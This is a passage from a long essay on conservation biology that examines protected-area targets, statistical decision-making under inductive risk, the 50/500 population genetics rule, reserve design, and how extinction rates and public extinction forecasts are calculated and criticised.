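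Wilson replied that Half-Earth need not change who owns the land, as long as nobody harms the nature on it. This rules out the worst abuses, but a farmer who may no longer clear or graze her land has still lost much of its value. Doak and colleagues had cited evidence that protected areas reduced poverty in Costa Rica and Thailand. That suggests parks can help the people around them on average, though some families may still have lost their fields. Other defenders of large reserves argue that critics count only injustice to humans, and that fairness requires people to share the Earth with other species. This position is coherent but doesn't explain why poor people in species-rich countries should give up so much of the human share.

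Governments settled on a smaller target in December 2022, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to conserve at least 30% of land and inland waters and 30% of the sea by 2030, while respecting the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities. By 2024 they had reached about 17.6% on land and 8.4% at sea. That year they also created a permanent body for indigenous peoples' role in the convention, and it first met in October 2025. A treaty that came into force in January 2026 lets governments create protected areas on the high seas. Nobody lives there, but fishing crews may still lose income.

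A target measured in area also makes it easy for governments to avoid the conflict by protecting land that nobody wants. In the same issue of *Nature* as Tallis and Lubchenco's appeal, the conservation scientist Bob Pressey cited an estimate that Costa Rica would have lost only 7% of its protected forests if it had left them unprotected. He wrote that most protected areas worldwide are also in places where the direct threat from people is low. A government that protects a remote mountain range displaces few people and gets closer to 30%, but it may save very few species.

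Climate change creates another difficulty, because reserves stay put while the conditions their species need move. *In the Climate Emergency, Conservation Must Become Survival Ecology* (2021) argues that preventing all extinctions is now impossible, and that conservationists should aim instead for a planet on which people and other species can thrive. That might mean moving species on a massive scale, or even trying to establish coral reefs and tropical forests in new places. The paper also recommends presenting conservation as self-interest, because appeals to altruism have raised only about $24.3 billion a year for protected areas, roughly the size of the beard-grooming industry. It treats the survival of people and of other species as a single challenge, much as Kareiva and Marvier did when they called the two fates deeply intertwined. This is plausible for a stable climate, which nearly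 every species needs, but less so for the Delta smelt, a small Californian fish whose protection can leave farmers with less water.

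## Acting before the evidence is complete

Advisers recommended two areas in Western New Guinea as parks before any biologist had been there. Soulé, who reported this, did not name the areas, but he heard the story from Jared Diamond, who studied the island's birds, so one of them may have been the Foja Mountains. *Avifauna of the Foja Mountains of western New Guinea* (Beehler, Diamond and colleagues, 2012) describes the early visits there. Diamond arrived by helicopter in October 1979 and spent eight days watching birds along a trail that his companion Wiwor cleared. He returned for two weeks in early 1981, the year the government fixed its park boundaries. He found the golden-fronted bowerbird, which zoologists had known since 1896 only from traders' skins of unknown origin. The next bird survey did not take place until 2005 because logistical and political difficulties delayed the expedition.

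A government that insisted on a proper survey of those mountains first might therefore have waited 24 years while logging continued. Mistakenly clearing a forest is also harder to reverse than mistakenly protecting one. If a park turns out to contain ordinary forest, the government can open it to loggers later, but it can't bring back a bird that lived only in a forest loggers have cleared. A mistaken park isn't always reversible either, because the people who lose land to it may not be able to resume their old lives.

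### Missed declines and false alarms

A biologist who wants to know whether a population is declining usually starts from the null hypothesis that it isn't, and rejects that only when her data would be surprising if it were true. Finding a decline that isn't there is a type I error, and missing a real one is a type II error. Scientists customarily limit the chance of a type I error, α, to 5%. The chance of a type II error, β, depends on the size of the decline, how much the counts vary and how many counts she has. The power of her test, 1 − β, is the chance that she will detect a real decline.

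Suppose that biologists survey 100 declining populations and 100 stable ones, with a statistical power of 30% to detect a decline. They will detect about 30 of the declines and pass the other 70 declining populations as stable. They will also raise a false alarm about 5 of the stable populations and pass the other 95. Of the 165 populations they pass, 70, or 42%, are in decline, so a finding of "no significant decline" from surveys like these is weak evidence that a population is stable.

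The biologists could catch more declines by accepting more false alarms. In a simple one-sided test with normally distributed errors, raising α from 5% to 20% would raise the power from 30% to about 61%. They would detect about 31 more of every 100 real declines, but raise 15 more false alarms for every 100 cases with no decline. They could instead keep α at 5% and reach 80% power by collecting about five times as much data, which is better if they have the time.

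Whether 31 declines are worth 15 false alarms depends on how much harm each mistake does, and no fact about the populations can settle that. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis might be wrong, and has to use values to judge how much risk to take. Conservation biology therefore depends on values in its statistics as well as in its goal. Other sciences also depend on values in their statistics, and the customary 5% threshold reflects a judgement that false alarms are the worse mistake.

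One way to avoid this problem is to report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, could report a 42% chance of decline and let an official decide how to respond. This division of labour seems sensible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem may return in another form if people's attitudes to risk affect what they believe.

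The philosopher Daniel Steel has a related worry about letting practical aims outrank truth in science. He describes an "Ibsen predicament", named after Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People*, in which a community's cherished goals depend on a seriously harmful activity, and exposing that harm would endanger the community. Conservation biologists would face one if their favourite kind of park turned out to hurt its neighbours. They can guard against it by using values to decide how much evidence they need before acting, but never to decide what the evidence is.

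Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Earl McCoy argued in 1993 that scientists should try hardest to avoid type II errors when environmental harm is at stake. This version of the precautionary argument corrects a bias in the usual statistics. But it can't be the whole policy, because a biologist could avoid every type II error by declaring all populations in decline. She also needs a way to weigh type II errors against type I errors.

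### How likely a harm has to be

Suppose a population will die out with probability $p$ unless the government stops the logging around it. Losing the population would cost $L$, and stopping the logging costs $C$. A government that acts pays $C$ whatever happens. A government that does nothing pays $L$ with probability $p$, or $pL$ on average. Acting is cheaper on average when

$$C < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

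If stopping the logging costs $2 million and losing the population would be a $20 million loss, the government should act whenever the probability of losing it is above 10%. If declining populations die out unless the logging stops, each population that the biologists judged stable still has a 42% chance of dying out, so the government should stop the logging even though the survey found no decline.

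That result assumes that half of all populations are in decline. If only one in ten were, a population that passed the same survey would have less than an 8% chance of being in decline, and the logging could continue. Someone has to supply that starting figure. In a crisis discipline it is often an educated guess, and much of Soulé's "intuition" goes into making it.

The rule also assumes that stopping the logging would certainly save the population. If it works only half the time, the government gets half as much for its money and the threshold doubles to 20%. The rule assumes, too, that the government has to decide now. If a year's delay would do little damage and another survey would settle the matter, waiting could be better than deciding now.

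The hardest assumption to accept is that $C$ and $L$ are in the same units. Someone who considers a species infinitely valuable might set $L$ at infinity, but then the threshold falls to zero and every population qualifies for protection, however remote the danger. A government with a limited budget would still have to choose which to protect. The rule is most useful for showing people what they disagree about, since two officials can agree on the probability but disagree about the size of the loss.

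### The 50/500 rule

Managers also wanted to know how small a population could safely get. In Soulé and Wilcox's 1980 volume of conference papers, the geneticist I. R. Franklin suggested that an effective population size of 50 would avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and that 500 would preserve enough genetic variation for the population to keep adapting.

Both numbers concern heterozygosity, roughly the chance that an individual carries two different versions of a gene. An ideal population of size $N$ loses $1/(2N)$ of its heterozygosity each generation. A population of 50 therefore loses 1% per generation and keeps about 90% after 10 generations, while a population of 10 loses 5% per generation and keeps about 60%. The threshold of 50 is a decision about how much loss to tolerate, because the loss changes gradually with population size. After 10 generations, a population of 40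 keeps 88% and one of 60 keeps 92%.

In 1985, Soulé gave a range where the rule gives 50, writing that inbreeding would do chronic harm below an effective size of "50 to 100". Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, concluded that an effective size of 50 is too small to prevent harm from inbreeding over five generations in the wild, and that a population needs at least 100 to limit the loss of fitness to 10%. They also proposed raising the rule's other threshold from 500 to 1,000.

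Franklin and two colleagues replied that the old rule was still valid. They said that Frankham and colleagues had neglected how natural selection can purge harmful genes from a small population, and had offered neither new data nor convincing theory for larger numbers. In *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000* (2014), Frankham and colleagues answered that they had reviewed the evidence on purging but reached a different conclusion, and had included unpublished data showing that 500 was too few. They added that even doubling the numbers might not be enough.

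The dispute matters because the rule has spread well beyond genetics. According to *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, it played an important part in shaping the criteria the World Conservation Union uses to list endangered species. Frankham and colleagues wanted to double the list's population thresholds too, which would make it easier for a species to qualify as threatened.

But a factor of two is no larger than the uncertainty in converting a head count to an effective size. According to *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026), the geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced the concept in 1931, calculated that a breed of nearly 700 horses had an effective size of only about two dozen, mainly because breeders used a few popular stallions. For most wild populations, nobody knows the ratio of effective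 size to head count. Frankham and colleagues recommend using averages of 0.1 to 0.2, adjusted for species with unusual life histories. At those ratios, an effective size of 500 corresponds to 2,500 to 5,000 animals.

Missing the threshold also doesn't mean a population is about to collapse. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* reports that hardly any livestock breeds reach an effective size of 1,000. But farmers feed and protect them, so this is only weak reassurance about wild animals.

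Fred Allendorf, who had defended the rule with Franklin, later raised a more basic criticism. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, point out that a population can keep most of its heterozygosity while losing most of its alleles, the different versions of a gene. Researchers found 45 alleles of one disease-resistance gene in 50 breeding pairs of Magellanic penguins. Two of those birds would be expected to retain 75% of the heterozygosity but could carry at most four of the 45 alleles. Losing rare alleles has little effect on how fast a population adapts at first, but it limits how far the population can eventually adapt.

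In December 2022, the governments that set the 30% target for protected areas also adopted a genetic indicator, the proportion of populations within each species that have an effective size above 500. According to Mergeay and colleagues, the guidelines advise each country to report on at least 100 species. Countries can't take DNA from all of those populations, so they may estimate effective size by multiplying a head count by an assumed ratio, or even estimate the head count from the area the population occupies. These rough estimates can be enough, because the country only has to know whether the effective size is above 500.

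The indicator can still give odd results. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* finds that the expanding otter population of Wales and England has an effective size clearly below 500. Baltic herring would pass easily, although overfishing helped cut their numbers in the central Baltic from about 31 billion to 9 billion between 1974 and 2021. Allendorf and colleagues calculate that a decline of that size would barely change the herring's heterozygosity but would reduce the expected number of alleles per gene by about 70%.

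Hoban, Forester and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop the indicator, accept this criticism in *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation*. They recommend that countries also report large falls in head counts and try to keep every genetically distinct population. They still defend the indicator because it is grounded in theory and officials who aren't geneticists can use it. This is a good defence as long as officials remember that the indicator is a rule of thumb. A fishery manager who treats 500 as a pass mark could let a huge population shrink by 90% without seeing anything wrong.

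### One large reserve or several small ones

Diamond's advice on reserve design was shakier at first. In 1975 he published a set of rules for planners. Several were fairly uncontroversial, such as that a larger reserve is better than a smaller one and that reserves are better close together than far apart. But he also held that one large reserve is better than several small ones with the same total area.

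He took this from the theory of island biogeography, which Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson developed in the 1960s. In their model, the number of species on an island settles at the point where new species arrive as fast as others die out. Large islands lose species more slowly, and islands near the mainland gain them faster. MacArthur and Wilson wrote that they did not seriously expect their formulas to fit future data for long.

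Wilson and his student Daniel Simberloff tested the model in the Florida Keys by hiring a pest control company to kill the animals on small mangrove islands. The number of species returned to roughly its earlier level, as the model predicted. But in 1976, after Diamond had published his rules, Simberloff reported that species replaced one another much more slowly than predicted.

That same year, Simberloff and Lawrence Abele showed that the preference for one large reserve didn't follow from the relationship between species and area. In a typical version of that relationship, a reserve with twice the area has only 1.2 times as many species. Suppose a region has 1,000 species, and a small reserve holds 400 of them. A reserve twice the size would hold 480. Two small reserves that each held 400 species independently would share about 160, so together they would hold about 640.

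Whether two small reserves hold more species than one large one depends on how many species the small ones share. If each small reserve held 400 species and they shared more than 320, they would hold fewer in total than the large reserve's 480. That could easily happen if the same hardy species survive in every small reserve, while species that need a lot of room survive in none. So Simberloff and Abele showed that Diamond's rule was unproven, but not that planners should prefer small reserves.

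Counting the species in a reserve when it is set up also doesn't show how long they will survive there. Soulé reported in 1985 that biologists had come to agree that several small sites could contain as many species as one large one, if nothing stopped the species from spreading between them, but that species generally died out faster in small sites. By then he and Simberloff were writing a paper on reserve design together. Others objected to comparing reserves with islands, because a forest bird can't live in the sea but can often live in the farmland between two reserves, though in smaller numbers.

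Planners needed a general answer less once they could compare actual sites by computer. They list the species in each place, set a target for each species and search for the smallest set of places that meets all the targets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exercise in Texas that aimed to include every vertebrate species in at least ten places. The planners found 32 networks of places that did so. They then compared the networks by economic cost and by the number of people living inside them, and found only two that no other network beat on both measures.

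Diamond's rule was reasonable advice for someone who had to draw a boundary in 1975 without knowing which species lived where, but poor advice for a planner who could protect either one large forest or several small ones with different species in each. Conservation biologists who advise early can reduce the harm from such advice by saying which parts rest on data and which on a model, so that planners know what to drop when the model fails.

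### Finding out what works

Simberloff could empty an island and count what came back, but managers rarely test their own work so directly. In the early 2000s the British ecologist William Sutherland and his colleagues began pressing for evidence-based conservation, modeled on evidence-based medicine. They found that people managing wetlands in eastern England relied mostly on common sense, experience and one another's advice, and very seldom on published research. Their project, Conservation Evidence, gathers studies that test particular actions and summarizes the results for managers.

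An untested practice may work well, but nobody knows how well, and the case for acting early depends on that. An emergency is a reason to act without knowing how likely the harm is, but it doesn't make the remedy effective. In the logging example, if the government's action always works, the government should act when the population has more than a 10% chance of dying out. If the action works only one time in 20, it would not be worth its cost even if the population were certain to die out.

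Managers can often learn whether a remedy works while they use it. If a government can't afford to fence 20 meadows at once, it can choose the first ten at random and count the plants in all 20. The other ten would have had to wait anyway, and by the time there is money to fence them, the manager will know more about whether fencing works.

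## How extinction rates are calculated

A government deciding whether to stop logging needs to know how likely a population is to die out. Biologists advising on a whole region need a similar figure for thousands of species at once, most of which nobody has studied. They have two main ways to get one: measure how much habitat has been lost and estimate how many species will eventually die out as a result, or count the species that have already died out and divide by the time it took. The first method gives a total and the second gives a rate, so the results can look very different even when both are right.

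### From lost habitat to lost species

The first method uses the species-area relationship, $S = cA^z$, the formula behind Wilson's estimate for Half-Earth. According to *Beyond species-area curves* (2026), Arrhenius proposed it in 1921, and it often fits the data well. Suppose a forest shrinks from area $A_0$ to area $A_1$. It held $cA_0^z$ species before and should eventually hold $cA_1^z$. Dividing the second number by the first removes $c$, so the share of species lost is

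$$1-\left(\frac{A_1}{A_0}\right)^z.$$

With $z = 0.25$, losing half the forest dooms about 16% of the species, and losing 90% dooms about 44%. The last tenth of the forest holds the other 56%, so clearing it would doom more species than clearing the first nine tenths did.

A biologist can use this formula without knowing how many species the forest has, which makes it useful in the tropics, but she does need to know $z$. For a forest that has lost 90% of its area, the formula predicts that 29% of species will be lost if $z$ is 0.15 and 55% if it is 0.35. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* (Chisholm, Lim and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual range of $z$ at 0.2 to 0.3. *Combined impacts of deforestation and wildlife trade on tropical biodiversity* used both 0.18 and 0.35 in its forecast for Borneo, Sumatra and the lands around them because the right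 value was uncertain.

The formula also counts a species as fully present until its last member dies. *Beyond species-area curves* models the "effective number of species", which gives more weight to common species than to rare ones. In the model, this number rises in a straight line with area once the area is large. Clearing the first tenth of a huge forest would then reduce the number as much as clearing the next tenth, whereas under the ordinary formula, clearing the first tenth would eliminate less than 3% of the forest's species.

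### Extinction debt

Species doomed by habitat loss don't all die out at once. A few old trees of a species may survive in a patch of forest for decades after the animals that spread their seeds have gone. Ecologists call the doomed species that still survive the "extinction debt."

Singapore shows how much difference extinction debt can make. Chisholm and colleagues report that its forest shrank from about 540 square kilometres in 1819 to 23 in 1992, a loss of 95.7%. With $z = 0.25$, the formula predicts the loss of about 55% of the 840 known tree species, or some 460. Herbarium records suggest that 112 have disappeared. Chisholm and colleagues estimated that another 89 died out before anyone could record them, which brings the total loss to less than a quarter. Even a $z$ of 0.15 predicts a loss of 38%.

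The formula may be wrong for Singapore, or many of the surviving species may be doomed, with their remaining trees taking a long time to die. The herbarium records fit both explanations. Waiting would eventually settle the matter, but trees can live for centuries, and finding fewer extinctions than predicted can't disprove a forecast that doesn't say when they will happen.

Pimm and colleagues (2014), in *The biodiversity of species and their rates of extinction, distribution, and protection*, a review in *Science*, argue that the method has passed several tests. In the eastern United States, the predicted number of extinctions closely matched the actual number. In South America's Atlantic Forest and the islands of Southeast Asia, where forest was cleared more recently, the predictions matched the number of threatened species. The American test is better because it counts actual extinctions.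 Specialists may classify a species as threatened because its habitat is shrinking, so deforestation can raise both the prediction and the number used to check it, whether or not the species ever die out.

### He and Hubbell's objection

The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell had another explanation for the missing extinctions. In *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (*Nature*, 2011), they argued that biologists were wrong to estimate extinctions by reading the species-area curve backwards. A biologist adds a species to the curve when she finds its first individual, but loggers eliminate the species only when they remove its last individual, which usually takes a much larger area. Hubbell told Scientific American, for *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, that reading the curve backwards assumes that "any loss of population,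 regardless of how small, commits a species to extinction".

Suppose a forest has four plots in a row, A, B, C and D, and 100 species. Each plot has 10 species that live nowhere else, and each pair of neighbouring plots shares another 20. A biologist who starts in A finds 30 species there, 60 by the time she has finished B, 90 after C and all 100 after D. Reading this species-area curve backwards, she predicts that clearing two plots will leave 60 species and eliminate 40. If loggers clear B and D, they eliminate only 20, because every other species survives in A or C. Her prediction is then double the actual loss, as He and Hubbell would expect. But if the loggers clear C and D, they eliminate 40, as she predicted.

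She could also have predicted too few extinctions. If she had surveyed B and C first, she would have found 80 species in the two plots and predicted a loss of 20, but the loggers could still have eliminated 40 by clearing C and D. Reading the curve backwards gives the right answer only when the land she surveyed has as many species as the land that survives, and the shape or position of the surviving land can make those numbers differ.

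Carsten Rahbek and Rob Colwell endorsed the paper's main argument in a *Nature* commentary, which the University of Copenhagen (2011) summarized. Other biologists sent *Nature* replies. Henrique Pereira and two colleagues objected that the result depends on which parts of a landscape people destroy, and Chris Thomas and Mark Williamson pointed out that species die out for many reasons besides habitat loss. *He and Hubbell reply* (2012) accepted the second point and rejected the first. Axelsen, Roll and colleagues (2013) then defended the backward method as correct in a comment on the original paper. He and Hubbell answered in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships* that the method overestimated extinction because of a sampling error.

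Pereira's side was right, at least about the word "always". Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, showed that the backward method corresponds to clearing a region from its edges inwards, and He and Hubbell's method to clearing it from the middle outwards. Either method can give the higher estimate, depending on where the species live. They then simulated both kinds of clearing, as well as random clearing, for amphibians, birds and mammals in nine regions on four continents. Clearing from the edges eliminated the most species, and random clearing the fewest.

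He and Hubbell were therefore right that the backward method tends to give higher figures, but those figures aren't mistaken if farms are advancing from the edges of the forest. Their own method also requires a biologist to know which species live only in the cleared area, and maps good enough to show that would leave little need for a formula.

The pattern of clearing affects immediate species loss more in large regions than in small ones. Chisholm and colleagues used a model of how trees spread to calculate the highest and lowest immediate losses that any pattern could cause. In a 50-hectare plot in Panama, the pattern made a modest difference. In the Brazilian Amazon, the highest estimate was 16 times the lowest for the same area cleared.

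These are immediate losses, and the ranking may change later. Scattered clearing eliminates few species at first because patches of forest survive across the region, but many patches may be too small to support their species for long. Pimm and colleagues write that severe fragmentation can cause many more extinctions than the usual formula predicts, and that observations confirm this. *Estimating species extinction rates* (He, Yang and Hubbell, 2012) describes the backward method as an estimate of imminent extinctions, rather than those to which species are already committed. On that reading, forecasting the eventual total requires adding an estimate of the extinction debt, which the area formula doesn't provide.

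The formula also assumes that cleared land supports none of the original species, which was badly wrong for Puerto Rico's forest birds. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* discusses a version that counts farmland and other altered land as partial habitat. Suppose farmers clear 90% of a forest, and each hectare of farmland is worth a fifth as much to the forest's birds as a hectare of forest. The birds then have the equivalent of 28% of their old habitat instead of 10%, and with $z = 0.25$ the predicted loss falls from 44% to 27%. To use this version, biologists need to do fieldwork to find out how much farmland is worth to each group of species.

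### Counting the dead

The second method starts with extinctions that have already happened. Biologists express the rate in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). There are roughly ten thousand bird species, so together they accumulate about a million species-years in a century. At 1 E/MSY, about one bird species would die out every hundred years.

Pimm and colleagues start the clock for each species when a taxonomist describes it. This leaves out the dodo, which died out before anyone had formally described it. Taxonomists have described 1,230 bird species since 1900, and 13 of these are extinct or possibly extinct. Together the 1,230 had been known for 98,334 species-years, an average of 80 years each, so the rate is

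$$\frac{13}{98{,}334}\times 10^6 \approx 132\ \text{E/MSY}.$$

The same calculation for other groups gives these results:

| Group | When described | Species | Extinct | E/MSY |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Birds | Before 1900 | 8,922 | 89 | 49 |
| Birds | Since 1900 | 1,230 | 13 | 132 |
| Amphibians | Before 1900 | 1,437 | 14 | 66 |
| Amphibians | Since 1900 | 4,972 | 22 | 107 |
| Mammals | Before 1900 | 2,983 | 36 | 72 |
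| Mammals | Since 1900 | 2,523 | 43 | 243 |

The rate is higher for recently described species in all three groups. Taxonomists tend to find widespread, common species first, so later discoveries are mostly rare species with small ranges, which die out more easily. Pimm and colleagues infer that the true rate is higher still, because many rare species will have disappeared before anyone described them.

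They summarize the current rate as about 100 E/MSY. This is a reasonable round number, but the exact figure depends on the method of averaging. The mean of the six rates is 112, while dividing total extinctions by total species-years gives 72. Rates for other groups of species differ more. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites 18 to 26 E/MSY for plants, and Pimm and colleagues cite 954 for North American freshwater snails.

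At 100 E/MSY, a group loses about 1% of its species in a century. At that rate, a forest would take more than 4,000 years to lose the 44% of species that the area formula predicts when 90% of the habitat is destroyed. Either extinction will become much faster or the formula overestimates the loss, and we can't tell which from a count of past extinctions.

The gap arises partly because the two methods deal with different causes of extinction. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes Kristen Saban and John Wiens's analysis of 912 extinctions from the last 500 years. Most were of species confined to islands, where people had often introduced predators and competitors such as rats, pigs and goats. Most species now under threat live on the mainland and are losing their habitat. Saban and Wiens found that past extinctions are a weak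 guide to which groups are at risk today. A low count of mainland extinctions therefore offers only limited reassurance about species in forests that people are still clearing.

Researchers can estimate future extinction rates by tracking how species move between risk categories on the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List. Pimm and colleagues cite a study of about 22,000 mammals, birds and amphibians, in which an average of 52 species a year moved one category closer to extinction. There are five steps from the safest category to extinction. If species took each step equally often, about ten of those 52 moves would be extinctions, a rate of roughly 450 E/MSY. Fewer species take the last step than this assumes, perhaps because conservationists give the most help to those closest to extinction.

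### The rate before people

To calculate how much people have increased extinction, biologists also need the background rate, the rate at which species would die out without people. Pimm and his co-authors once used a benchmark of 1 E/MSY, but in 2014 they lowered it to about 0.1. At that rate, the world would lose one bird species about every thousand years.

A current rate of 100 E/MSY is 100 times the old benchmark of 1 E/MSY and 1,000 times the new one of 0.1. When Pimm and colleagues wrote that species were dying out 1,000 times faster than normal, a reader could easily have thought that extinctions had become ten times as frequent, but much of the change came from lowering the estimated rate for the distant past.

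Their first evidence for the lower figure comes from fossils. The fossil record is too coarse to track most species, so palaeontologists usually count genera, groups of closely related species. They have found 0.165 extinctions per million genus-years for mammals over the last 66 million years, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for several groups of marine invertebrates in more recent times. A genus lasts until its last species dies out, so species should disappear faster than genera. Pimm and colleagues expect the difference to be small, because many genera have only one species and related species often face the same dangers.

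They also use family trees that biologists reconstruct from the DNA of living species. If new species form at a rate $\lambda$ and die out at a rate $\mu$, the number of species grows as

$$S_t = S_0 e^{(\lambda-\mu)t}.$$

The newest branches of the tree have not yet had time to die out, so the number of branches should appear to grow faster near the present, and the size of this upturn should indicate the extinction rate, $\mu$. But 80% of the trees in one collection had no upturn. Taken literally, this would mean that no species in those groups ever went extinct, which can't be true. Pimm and colleagues take the missing upturn as a sign that background extinction was low, but they concede that the result depends partly on which populations taxonomists call species.

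Their last argument is less convincing. The net growth rate, $\lambda - \mu$, is typically around 0.1 new species per species per million years, and there is no sign that most groups were shrinking before people arrived. They conclude that extinction was generally slower than net growth, but this evidence shows only that extinction was slower than the formation of new species. If species formed at a rate of 1.0 and died out at 0.9, net growth would still be 0.1, but the background extinction rate would be nine times what they estimated.

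*Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) also concludes that the background rate is substantially below 1 E/MSY. Three of its five authors, including Pimm, had worked on the 2014 review, so its support is only partly independent. Even by the old benchmark, though, birds, mammals and amphibians are dying out dozens of times faster than they would without people. The evidence for a large human effect is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 1,000.

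### Species nobody has checked

Biologists can calculate a rate in E/MSY without knowing how many species exist, but they need that total to convert the rate into a number of extinctions. Taxonomists have described about 1.9 million animal species, and Pimm and colleagues list estimates of the true total that include 5 million, 8.7 million and 11 million. If all animals were dying out at 100 E/MSY, about 500 species would go extinct each year if the total were 5 million, and 1,100 if it were 11 million. The rate may not apply to animals as a whole, because it comes from vertebrates and most animal species are insects.

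Biologists know little about how insects are faring. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) used IUCN Red List data covering 163,022 species, 989 of them extinct. The IUCN had assessed at least one species in nearly every genus of birds and mammals, but in only 10% of mollusc genera and 3% of the genera of arthropods, the group that includes insects.

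Among genera with at least one assessed species, 1.6% of bird and mammal genera have died out, compared with 0.32% of arthropod genera. Wiens and Saban argue that arthropod extinctions really are rarer, because they found similarly low percentages for fishes and amphibians, which the IUCN has assessed thoroughly. But the assessed arthropods are not a random sample. The arthropod figure is too low if specialists began with familiar, widespread species, and too high if they began with species they were worried about.

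Even for a well-known species, it is hard to tell when extinction has happened. *The epistemological implications of species extinction* quotes the definition that "a species is extinct when its last member has died", but biologists almost never see that death and have to infer it from failed searches. If they give up too early, they may stop protecting a species that could still recover. Biologists thought the Lord Howe Island stick insect was extinct until it was found alive in 2001. If they wait too long, the count of extinctions falls behind the true number.

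That delay could make extinction seem to be slowing when it isn't, because many species that died out recently will not be on the list yet. Wiens and Saban found that losses of genera peaked between the 1870s and the 1900s and have since declined. They checked the result by adding 37 genera that the IUCN lists as possibly extinct. The peak did not move, though some decades since the 1960s now showed relatively high losses. The delay therefore seems to explain only part of the decline.

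Wiens gives conservation work as one reason for the decline. Pimm and colleagues cite an estimate that mammals, birds and amphibians would have moved towards extinction 20% faster over four decades without it. The extinction total doesn't distinguish species that conservationists rescued from those that were never in danger.

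## Public extinction forecasts and their critics

Newspapers usually report extinction rates as a number of species lost per year or per day rather than in E/MSY. The best-known figure, 40,000 species a year, comes from *The Sinking Ark* (1979) by Norman Myers, who later devised the concept of biodiversity hotspots.

### Forty thousand species a year

The figure of 40,000 species extinctions a year began as a supposition. The science writer Ridley quotes the passage, in which Myers wrote "Let us suppose" that the last quarter of the century would eliminate one million species. Myers described this as "a far from unlikely prospect". Dividing one million species by 25 years gives 40,000 a year.

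Meadows explains how Myers reached his figure of a million extinctions. Myers estimated that tropical rainforests held 1.75 to 2 million species and that a third to a half of the forest would be gone by 2000. He assumed that species disappear in proportion to forest, so the rainforests would lose 600,000 to 1 million species. Other habitats might lose as many as 400,000, which made a million look conservative.

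The assumption of proportional loss contradicts the field's own formula. With $z = 0.25$, losing a third to a half of the forest dooms about 10% to 16% of its species, so Myers's inputs give roughly 170,000 to 320,000 doomed rainforest species. Many of those would still have been alive in 2000 as part of the extinction debt. Meadows's summary contains a smaller error, converting the million extinctions to "over 130 species a day" instead of about 110.

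Myers expected the rainforests to lose at least a third of their species in 25 years. Nobody counted the losses as they happened, so we can check his forecast only against later estimates. *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) gives one of the highest, estimating that 7.5% to 13% of all known species have died out since about 1500.

### Forecasts with a date and forecasts without one

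Thomas Lovejoy supplied the extinction projection for the *Global 2000 Report to the President* (1980), which brought the issue to the American government. The report warned that the world could lose hundreds of thousands of species by 2000, perhaps 20% of the total, as their habitats vanished. Even Cowie and colleagues' estimate of losses over five centuries falls well short of that. Lovejoy's defenders could point out that the report described the species as "irretrievably lost", which might include species that were doomed but still alive. That reading makes the forecast easier to defend, but it also means nobody could have tested it in 2000.

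Paul Ehrlich went further. According to Spiked's *Extinct arguments* (2001), he said in 1981 that half the world's species would probably be gone by 2000 and the other half by 2025. That forecast was wrong. Others were also pessimistic. *Mass extinction*, a journal article that reviewed forecasts by Myers, Soulé, Wilson and others, found general agreement that the world was losing several species a day and might be losing several an hour by 2000.

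In *The Diversity of Life* (1992), Wilson used the species-area formula to derive his best-known figure, 27,000 species a year. GUE's *Ecology, Conservation and Extinction*, a summary on a diving organization's website, reports that he started from five million rainforest species and a 2% annual loss of forest. With $z = 0.25$, those inputs give about 25,000 doomed species a year, close to his figure. But Wilson wrote of species "doomed" each year, while the summary describes them as "going extinct each year", a much stronger claim.

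Newspapers sometimes distinguished species doomed to extinction from those already extinct. What Is Missing? quotes a 1991 *New York Times* article that described 50,000 species a year as "being doomed to eventual extinction". A careful reader would have understood that these species might still exist. Like other forecasts of extinction debt, this one gave no date, and it depended on the method that He and Hubbell later criticized. It remains untested, so it has not been shown to be wrong.

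### What the skeptics got right

The economist Julian Simon and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked in the 1980s what evidence supported the forecasts. Myers himself had put the known rate for the twentieth century at about one species a year, so his forecast required a rate tens of thousands of times higher. In *The Statistical Flummery About Species Loss*, Simon complained that the observed rates were "wildly at variance" with the forecasts. Nobody had observed such an increase, so he and Wildavsky could challenge the forecasts without proving that extinction was rare.

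The critics had a stronger case with birds, because people notice when birds disappear. Ridley points out that eastern America lost only one bird species locally, Puerto Rico seven and Brazil's Atlantic Forest none, although each region lost more than 90% of its forest. Extinction debt may explain part of the shortfall, but a skeptic could fairly ask for evidence of the predicted extinctions.

The biologists' best reply to Simon and Wildavsky is that a short list of known extinctions proves little, because the IUCN has evaluated only 1.6% of described invertebrate species and is slow to declare even a bird extinct. Cowie and colleagues found Bachman's warbler still listed as critically endangered, for example, though the last confirmed sighting was in 1988.

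Counts from well-studied groups show a large increase in the extinction rate. Yale E360's *Global Extinction Rates* (2020) describes a study led by Gerardo Ceballos, which found that 477 vertebrate species had disappeared since 1900, about 1% of those known. At a background rate of 2 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), which is higher than most estimates, about ten would have died out. The skeptics were right that no evidence supported the figure of 40,000 a year, but any who concluded that nothing unusual was happening were mistaken.

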